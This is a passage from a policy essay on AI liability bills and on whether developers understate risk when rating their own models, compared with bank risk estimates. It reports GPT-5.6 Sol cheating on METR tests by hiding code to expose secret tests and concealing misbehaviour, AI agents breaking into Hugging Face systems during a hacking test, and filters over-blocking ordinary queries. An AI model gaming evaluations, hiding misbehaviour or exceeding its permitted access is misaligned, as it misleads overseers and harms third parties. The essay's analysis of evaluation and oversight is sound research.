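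The verifiers also have mixed incentives. The developer chooses its verifier and would presumably pay it, which favours lenient verifiers. But the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. The bill would also protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few small auditing firms would accept the work, because one missed warning could bring a billion-dollar claim. But it also removes victims' lawsuits as a reason for care, so much would depend on how willing the government was to revoke licences.

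California's law does not require developers to hire a verifier. The state agency must publish a statement that its standards are not an endorsement of any AI system.

### Whether a lower risk estimate earns more relief

Unlike the IRB formula, none of the AI measures rewards each cut in a risk estimate. A developer that published the required documents under SB 3444 would get the same immunity whether its transparency report described a harmless model or an alarming one, so it would gain little by slightly understating the risk.

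Under SB 3444's one exception, a developer would not need a protocol or report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk between that model and one it had already evaluated. The developer would keep the immunity, save the cost of the work, and avoid publishing test results that victims might later use against it. It would judge for itself whether the exception applied, and a court might review that judgement only after a catastrophe.

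The text does prevent the easiest abuse, in which a developer releases a series of models, each a little more capable than the one before, and claims that no single step was material. The bill compares a new model with one that the developer has evaluated, so all the improvements since that evaluation count together. The developer would still decide how much improvement is material.

The FRONTIER Act bases duties on computing power, revenue and spending, which a developer cannot lower by being optimistic about risk. A company with $12 billion of revenue and $15 billion of spending over three years would need a licensed verifier even if it considered its models completely safe. This design is better than Basel II's for getting honest estimates, but it does not reflect differences in risk between two companies of the same size.

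The EU AI Act's safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but its own low estimate of the risk brings relief from those duties only if the Commission accepts it.

### What a flat benefit rewards

If the benefit is the same whatever the framework contains, a developer has a reason to promise as little as the law allows. SB 3444 strengthens that reason because the developer keeps its immunity only if it followed its protocol. Suppose the immunity is worth $40 million a year, as in the example with a 5% chance of harm. If the chance that a court later finds a breach is 2% for a vague protocol and 20% for a detailed one with firm deadlines and stopping points, the developer loses $0.8 million on average with the vague protocol and $8 million with the detailed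 one, which also costs more to carry out. A careful lawyer would advise the company to write that it "may consider" further safeguards rather than commit to them.

The problem with banks was different, because a bank had to produce a number that a supervisor could at least compare with later defaults. A vague promise is hard to test because much conduct would satisfy it.

A capability threshold in a framework also gives developers a reason to underestimate. Suppose a developer scores a model's ability to help build a biological weapon from 0 to 100, and its framework requires stronger safeguards from 50 upwards. If those safeguards cost $200 million in spending and lost sales, a developer with a true score of 52 gains $200 million by reporting 49, while one with a true score of 90 gains nothing by reporting 70. A bank gains a little from every small understatement, but a developer gains only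 from one that takes the score below the threshold. The incentive to understate is therefore strongest when an honest assessment is already a close call, which is also when an outsider would find it hardest to show that the lower score was wrong.

This can happen without legal relief, because the saving comes from the developer's own framework. But legal relief can strengthen the incentive to score a model low. If a law gives immunity to developers that follow their frameworks, a developer that scores its model at 49 can skip the safeguards and keep its immunity. It loses the immunity only if a court decides it was reckless in scoring the model below 50.

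The FRONTIER Act also leaves the thresholds to developers, but it would require the largest ones to let a verifier see the unredacted test results. A false statement in a transparency report could cost up to $1 million a day, unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, which is more than a fifth of the yearly revenue of a company just above the cutoff for the largest developers, but a much smaller share for companies well above it. The good-faith exception is reasonable because it protects honest mistakes, but it would also protect a developer that always chose the more convenient of two defensible methods. Most of the German and European bias in PDs could have arisen that way.

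### The case for relief

Supporters argue that developers need something in return for opening themselves to scrutiny, and that uncertainty about liability keeps useful products away from people. The RISE Act's findings claim that unclear liability "impedes the responsible integration of these beneficial technologies" into medicine, law and finance. Under the bill, the developer would disclose how its product works and where it fails, and in exchange the professional who uses it would take responsibility for using it properly.

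The exchange makes sense for a doctor, who has a duty to understand the tools she uses and can refuse a bad one. It makes much less sense for SB 3444, because the victims of a biological weapon did not choose the model or read its transparency report.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Jamie Radice, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that approaches like it "focus on what matters most", which she described as reducing the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), which quotes her, also reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025. The bill defines which serious harms the immunity covers, but it does not make the immunity depend on reducing them. As with the banks' letters of 2001, a company that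 sincerely cared about safety and one that only wanted less liability would have supported the same text.

Relief can also encourage developers to accept testing, and the federal agreement in SB 3444 is the best example. Government access to a model is valuable, particularly for cyber and biological risks, where officials may have classified knowledge that the developer lacks. But a developer could get the same immunity by publishing its own documents, so it would have little reason to give the government access. If the bill had offered immunity only to developers that accepted federal tests, the public would at least have received some benefit in exchange for the immunity.

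Gersbach and Wehrspohn's argument about rating systems also applies here, because most of the benefit of a good evaluation goes to people other than the developer that pays for it, which is a good reason for the government to share the cost. A grant towards testing, like the lump sum that Feess and Hege preferred, would be easier to control than an immunity whose value rises with the danger of the model.

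Another argument is that developers should face one set of rules instead of many. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI, who testified for SB 3444, objected to a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade association CCIA, told a panel in December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was one national standard that companies could follow in every state (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He thought inconsistent rules were especially costly for small businesses.

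The CCIA's chief economist has estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about frontier safety rules, which affect only a few large companies that can afford to follow several similar laws. SB 3444 offered a less sweeping remedy than pre-emption for differing state laws, since it would accept compliance with another state's substantially similar framework.

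Finally, some argued that voluntary schemes should come first because nobody yet knew what to require. In 2024 the AI developer Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought that building a prototype and gathering evidence was the way to learn what would work. California's law follows this approach. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a June version of the bill, quotes Anthropic's statement and describes how the company's view has changed since.

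### The case against relief

By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the risks were "clearly here" and called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". He wanted frontier models to undergo compulsory tests by qualified outsiders, as aircraft do, and regulators to block any that failed. Anthropic proposed that an independent evaluator see the developer's full risk report and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment of the overall risk. Amodei was arguing more for mandatory tests than against immunity, but if tests are compulsory, there is no need to offer developers anything in return for accepting them. Anthropic would have to pass the tests too, although a large company can bear the cost more easily than a new competitor.

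Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. If he is right, lawmakers would not need to offer immunity to get these measures.

The more basic objection is that liability is part of the penalty that keeps a developer careful and its reports truthful. Basel II created the saving in the under-reporting inequality, whereas an immunity like the one in SB 3444 would reduce the penalty.

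The developer with a 5% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion harm and an even chance of losing in court has an expected liability of $50 million a year. A better safety programme would cost $15 million a year and halve the chance of harm. Without immunity, the programme cuts expected liability by $25 million, so it is worth buying. With immunity, only the $10 million of expected liability for recklessness remains, so the programme saves $5 million, a third of its cost. Immunity would therefore remove the financial reason to buy the programme, though the company may still buy it because its staff care about safety or because a disaster would ruin its reputation.

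The recklessness exception could also leave a developer with better tests worse off, just as a better rating system could leave a bank worse off. If a developer tests thoroughly, finds a danger and releases the model anyway, a court could treat its test records as evidence of recklessness, while a developer that ran only weak tests would have no such records.

Liability is an imperfect deterrent for the worst outcomes. A developer, like Colliard's failed bank, can pay only so much, so liability for a $10 trillion harm deters its owners no more than liability for a harm just large enough to bankrupt it. This is a good reason to check models before release but a weak one for granting immunity, because the immunity in SB 3444 would begin at $1 billion, which the largest developers could pay.

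California has moved in the opposite direction on liability. Since January 2026, its AB 316 has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains. Under SB 3444, a developer could claim immunity for two kinds of harm, and one of them would be harm that a model caused without human intervention.

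Opponents of pre-emption worry more about losing future rules than about lawsuits. In June, 203 state lawmakers wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill to require published safety plans died after the White House opposed it. He said of the proposed three-year freeze on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July version of the FRONTIER Act had no time limit, though it covered fewer subjects and left states free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children.

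*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote for the July version, defended the limit on states by saying it matched the areas the federal law would regulate. Alan Butler, of the privacy group EPIC, thought Congress should instead find the strongest state protections and match them. Trahan's November outline is close to his position, and it would give up much of what the industry wanted, because a developer could still face a stricter law in any state.

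An immunity could be designed to keep some of the penalty, as in the RISE Act. A developer that discovered a serious new way for its product to fail would have 30 days to update its documents. If it did not, and the omission caused harm, it would lose its immunity for that harm. This would give a developer that knew of a danger a strong financial reason to disclose it. But the rule would cover only failures the developer discovers, so it would do nothing about a developer that had avoided looking for them.

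## How AI developers judge their own models

A developer whose model crosses a threshold in its own safety framework has to pay for stronger safeguards, and may also have to delay the model or limit who can use it. Developers have now judged enough models for outsiders to ask whether developers tend to reach the cheaper conclusion, that a model has not crossed a threshold.

Users notice when filters catch ordinary queries. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, with extra filters for questions about biology, hacking and building AI models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post in his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz estimated that about 5% of ordinary queries set off a filter. An older, weaker model then answered those queries. He thought the trade-off was worthwhile because the alternative was no public access to a model this strong,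 but he called the range of biology questions that set off the filter "sometimes comically" broad.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic began blocking about 85% fewer biology questions to reduce false alarms. It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic may have corrected an over-cautious filter or given in to customers, and the 85% figure is consistent with either.

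### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described test results only a few days old and a conclusion from the night before. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company confirmed the rating, its first at that level. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, puts a model there if it meets either of two conditions:

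- It can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working attacks for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when a person gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In sessions led by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the computer's browser opened a file.

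Partly because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. The rating also led the company to open advanced cyber work to only a small group of testers at first and to add checks that it warned would sometimes stop legitimate work. Another cause of the delay was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks.

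This finding goes against the company's interest, but it is a weak test of its honesty. In the earlier example of a framework with a threshold of 50, a developer with a true score of 90 gained nothing by reporting 70, since both scores are over the threshold. Astra's results also seem to be well over the relevant threshold rather than just over it, and OpenAI would have struggled to defend a lower rating once customers had the model.

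The August announcement is better evidence, because OpenAI still had doubts and treated them as a reason for caution. Anthropic had done the same a year earlier with Claude Opus 4. According to its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. Under a rule like this, a developer spends more to release a model when it is unsure of the risks.

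A developer that reports a dangerous model also tells customers and investors that the model is unusually capable, which probably offsets some of the disadvantage of a high risk rating. A bank gets no such commercial benefit from reporting a high probability of default, because risky loans make it look like a worse bank.

The rating did not stop the release either. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The company had judged that these reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it, a judgement that is harder to check than the rating. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. About one request in twelve therefore got past Astra, though there are other filters besides the model. In simulations that OpenAI designed after the Hugging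 Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If there were 100 such tests, a model that attacks 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not attacking in any of them.

A developer can therefore be frank about what a model can do but optimistic about its safeguards, much as the German researchers suspected that banks would rather understate the loss given default than the probability of default. There is no sign that OpenAI did this. But OpenAI named no outside body in its announcement that had reviewed its judgement of the model's capabilities or of the safeguards, although outsiders had helped test the safeguards by attacking them.

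### Anthropic's finding on novel weapons

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the test report released with the model on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

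It reasoned mainly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across the tests, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had limited Mythos 5.1's ability to stand in for scarce human experts and kept it below CB-2. The evidence on those weaknesses comes largely from a small number of specialists who work with a model and rate its strategic judgement and technical advice.

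Anthropic had used the same kind of comparison in July for Claude Opus 5. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, where Mythos 5 had not passed a threshold, the company found Opus 5 roughly as capable and concluded that it had not passed either. This is sensible if the judgement of Mythos 5 was right, but if it was too low, the error carries over to every later model judged this way. Anthropic had called its judgement of Mythos 5 much less clear than those for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if they had it without safeguards.

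Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the finding let it avoid only whatever else CB-2 would have required. For cyberattacks, it temporarily chose a wider margin of safety while it worked on false alarms.

Opus 5 is a better example of a judgement that spared the developer a burden. Anthropic placed it below CB-2 as well, but released it with lighter biology filters than Fable 5 had. Mowshowitz read the results as showing that Opus 5 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology, and asked why Fable needed stricter filters if Opus did not. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and tended to over-engineer. These faults may limit a weapons project, but a skilled user might work around them. The Opus line had the lighter filters for two months. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5,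 Its Most Powerful Model Yet* noted that the next model got the full protections because Anthropic considered its biology and cyber abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5.1.

### A doubling that depends on attribution

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It found that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), two outside evaluators tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In the system card's executive summary, Anthropic cited external testing to support its finding on research but not its finding on weapons.

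The words "sustained" and "because of AI" leave a lot of room for judgment. A project that took ten months two years ago might take four today, a pace 2.5 times as fast. Nobody can directly observe how much of that speedup came from AI and how much from extra staff and computing power. If staff and computing power explain a factor of 1.4, AI explains about 1.8, which is below the threshold. If they explain only 1.2, AI explains about 2.1, which is above it.

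*Section 1*, a researcher's notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model's gains were above the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research, but was less confident in its conclusion than before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed Anthropic's finding for a later model. He cited a METR estimate that an internal model had sped up work by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as 3. The estimate is second-hand and concerns a different model, so it cannot show that Anthropic was wrong, but it suggests that the true figure may be close enough to two that the answer depends on the method.

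The tests become less useful as models improve. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic must then rely on the impressions of its staff, who know which answer would cost the company less.

Some judgements have gone against the developer's own interests. After several of its models misbehaved in cyber tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It had also given up revenue by limiting Mythos Preview to partners who would use it for cyber defence.

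### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated repeatedly. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests for the final answer. In another, it extracted source code that contained the answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts.

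| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured time horizon depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 100 hours, and it solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes the cheating attempts (three of the remaining six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it is shorter than 100 hours under the first rule, exactly 100 hours under the second and longer under the third.

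There is a case for each rule. A company that wants honest work from the model should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about misuse might count it as success, because breaking into a test takes skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, even though that rule sounds neutral.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the lowest would make the model about equal to Claude Opus 4.6, released months earlier, and weaker than Mythos. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This outside assessment relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

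The underlying measurements were already limited. When METR (2026) revised its test set in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The trend also changed somewhat with the mix of tasks.

A bank faces a similar choice when it decides which years of defaults to use. In the ECB's illustration, leaving out the crisis years halved the average default rate, while METR's highest estimate is about 24 times its lowest. Bank supervisors had rules about which years counted and could order a correction, but no regulator has yet decided how to score a model that cheats. METR published all three estimates, whereas a bank submits one. A developer that reported only the 11.3-hour estimate would have followed the standard method without lying.

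Publishing results under both the old and the new method lets outsiders see how much the change affects the results. OpenAI (2026) did this to some extent for Astra. On 22 September it added a note to the system card saying that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix.

### When the developer rewrites the threshold

Under Basel II, a bank chose the inputs to a formula that the Basel Committee wrote. An AI developer picks the tests for its own models and also sets the threshold, which it can change from one model to the next.

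Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, the new version puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic also began publishing regular Risk Reports on all its models, and must explain how a significantly more capable model changes the previous report. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Presumably, Anthropic reasoned that pausing when it wasn't ahead would slow the company without slowing AI.

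Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) changed the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic calls a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' policy changes, the old wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it could in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

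A model that gives a well-resourced team significant help without replacing the best specialists could cross the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic described Mythos 5 in similar terms in June, soon after the change. Mythos 5 might have stayed below the old threshold too, since the old wording was vague enough to allow either answer. A more precise definition is also easier to test, and the ECB found that some banks' errors came from unclear rules. Still, Anthropic wrote the clarification and would have borne the burden of a stricter reading.

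By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research, and changes to how the company reviews such reports.

An overall assessment has no sharp line like the 50 in the earlier example, so a company gains little from a small understatement. This is a good argument for softer thresholds, and it resembles Colliard's case for flatter capital requirements. But an outsider can at least ask whether a company has crossed a sharp line, and it is much harder to show that an overall assessment should have come out differently.

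If self-interest drove the changes, companies would tend to loosen thresholds shortly before a model would have crossed them, and the companies under the most commercial pressure would tend to do so most. A handful of revisions at a few companies is far too few to test this.

### Why nobody can repeat the German study

Behn and colleagues could measure bias in banks' risk estimates because they had thousands of loans, a record of which borrowers defaulted, and a group of loans whose estimates did not yet affect capital requirements. None of these has an equivalent for AI developers' assessments of their own models.

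There are few frontier models, and the events that thresholds concern have not happened. If each of ten models had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 74% chance of seeing none in three years. A developer that had put the risk at 0.1% would then look just as accurate as one that had put it at 1%. Safeguards also make it harder to tell why nothing has happened. If nobody builds a weapon with a model, the model may have been incapable, the filters may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

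Smaller incidents are more common, and they can change a risk estimate, as when Anthropic raised its own from "very low" to "low". But they are a poor substitute for defaults, because companies find many of them in their own systems and decide which to report.

AI regulators also have nothing like the German credit register. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the rules for models that companies use only internally, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. California's SB 53 requires confidential summaries of risk but not the test data behind them, and neither it nor New York's RAISE Act has a mechanism for independent verification. In Europe, the developer decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Internal models rarely produce evidence that outsiders could use, such as user complaints or researchers' findings.

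Every rating a developer gives its own new model has consequences for the developer, so there is no comparison group like the German loans that had not yet moved to IRB.

### A blind comparison

A study could create such a group by having several teams rate the same model against the same written threshold, with equal access, computing budgets and time. The teams would include the developer's own staff, a competitor's staff, and independent or government evaluators. The organisers would hide the model's name where they could, although a competent team might guess it from the model's style. Each team would record its probability that the model is above the threshold before seeing any other team's answer.

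The comparison has to separate self-interest from ordinary differences in caution, which was the difficulty that Plosser and Santos faced with banks. Two developers that rate each other's models can do this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's rating | 30% | 55% |
| Developer B's rating | 60% | 35% |

Developer A rates its own model 30 points lower than B rates it, and B rates its own model 20 points lower than A rates it. On average, the developers are 25 points more lenient towards their own models. If A were just less cautious than B in general, it might give both models 30% while B gave both 55%. A would then rate its own model 25 points lower than B rated it, B would rate its own model 25 points higher than A rated it, and the average difference would be zero.

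Competitors have an incentive to rate a rival's model as dangerous, so the study also needs neutral teams. Researchers could tell a random half of the evaluators that their rating would determine the model's safeguards, and the other half that it was only for research. The difference between the two groups' ratings would measure the effect of the stakes, as the gap between German loans under IRB and loans still waiting to move to it did.

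With only ten models in the study, four neutral teams for each, and ratings that typically scatter by 20 points, a bias of less than about 14 points would be hard to tell from chance. The teams could also all make the same mistake, for example if none of them knew how to get the best out of a model. The organisers could check for this by including older models whose abilities users have since discovered. They would also need tight security, because the teams would have to test versions without safeguards.

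### Outside evaluators

Developers already let outsiders test their models, but on the developers' terms. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post that reported the results. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information, and did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

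METR supported the arrangement as a way to work out how outside testing should operate, and the access had some value. OpenAI provided the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), reports of internal incidents and a version of the model without its safeguards. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured that these faults were easy to see, since OpenAI would probably notice worse ones too. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thought deep access to a company's internal systems was necessary because an evaluator cannot tell from a short test before release whether a model has done this.

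An evaluator that depends on a developer for access also has a reason not to upset it. The FRONTIER Act would not fix this, because developers would still choose their own verifiers. A public body that assigned evaluators to developers and paid the evaluators from a levy on the industry would remove most of this problem.

### Internal audit

Banks and listed companies generally have an internal audit department, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, proposed the same for AI developers. They argued that existing outside tests cover particular capabilities and safeguards, and found little evidence that anyone checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. They divided the work into three levels:

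- Audits of the model check whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour. They give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways to get round safeguards.
- Audits of the surrounding systems check access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents.
- Audits of governance check who may approve a release, and who can override a warning. They are cheaper and stay valid for longer.

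Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major releases, so a yearly audit would reach some models only after they had been replaced. They therefore suggest auditing at different frequencies for different levels. They also see advantages in a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists, which limits how many people see the most sensitive information.

A governance audit could address biased estimates directly. The auditor could check that evaluators had fixed their method before they saw the results and had kept the results of any method they dropped. That would expose an analyst who tried two ways of scoring and reported the one that would cost the developer less. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, described how one team at Anthropic tested that model, another criticised the first team's work, the findings went to the officer responsible for the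 framework, and the chief executive made the decision. An internal auditor would instead answer to the board.

ECB inspectors found thousands of faults in banks' models even though the banks had internal auditors, which is a reason to expect only modest results from internal audit at AI developers. Internal auditors also work for the company they audit, and at a young AI company their pay may include shares whose value depends on the next release.

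### Borrowing from bank supervision

Three devices from bank regulation seem more promising, because they either reduce the gain from a low estimate or make one easier to detect.

A floor would require a basic set of safeguards for every model above a certain size, whatever its score. In the earlier example, a developer with a true score of 52 saved $200 million by reporting 49. If every large model had to have $120 million of safeguards, the saving would fall to $80 million. Some developers would pay for safeguards that their harmless models do not need, just as a leverage ratio makes some safe banks hold more capital than they need. Anthropic's choice to give Opus 5.5 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1 works a little like a floor, except that the company can reverse it.

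A compulsory margin for error would make developers act early, say at a score of 40 when the real danger begins at 50. Developers would still have an incentive to understate scores, because one whose model truly scored 42 could gain by reporting 39. But that understatement would do less harm, since the model would still be below 50. The practice of treating a model as above the danger threshold when the company cannot rule it out has a similar effect, provided that the company does not decide when its doubts are resolved.

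Regular inspection, of the kind the ECB carried out, is the most demanding check. AI inspectors would need to see discarded tests, early versions of thresholds and models in internal use. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. AI inspectors would have fewer settled standards than bank or nuclear inspectors, so they would probably have to spend much of their first few years deciding what makes a test sound.
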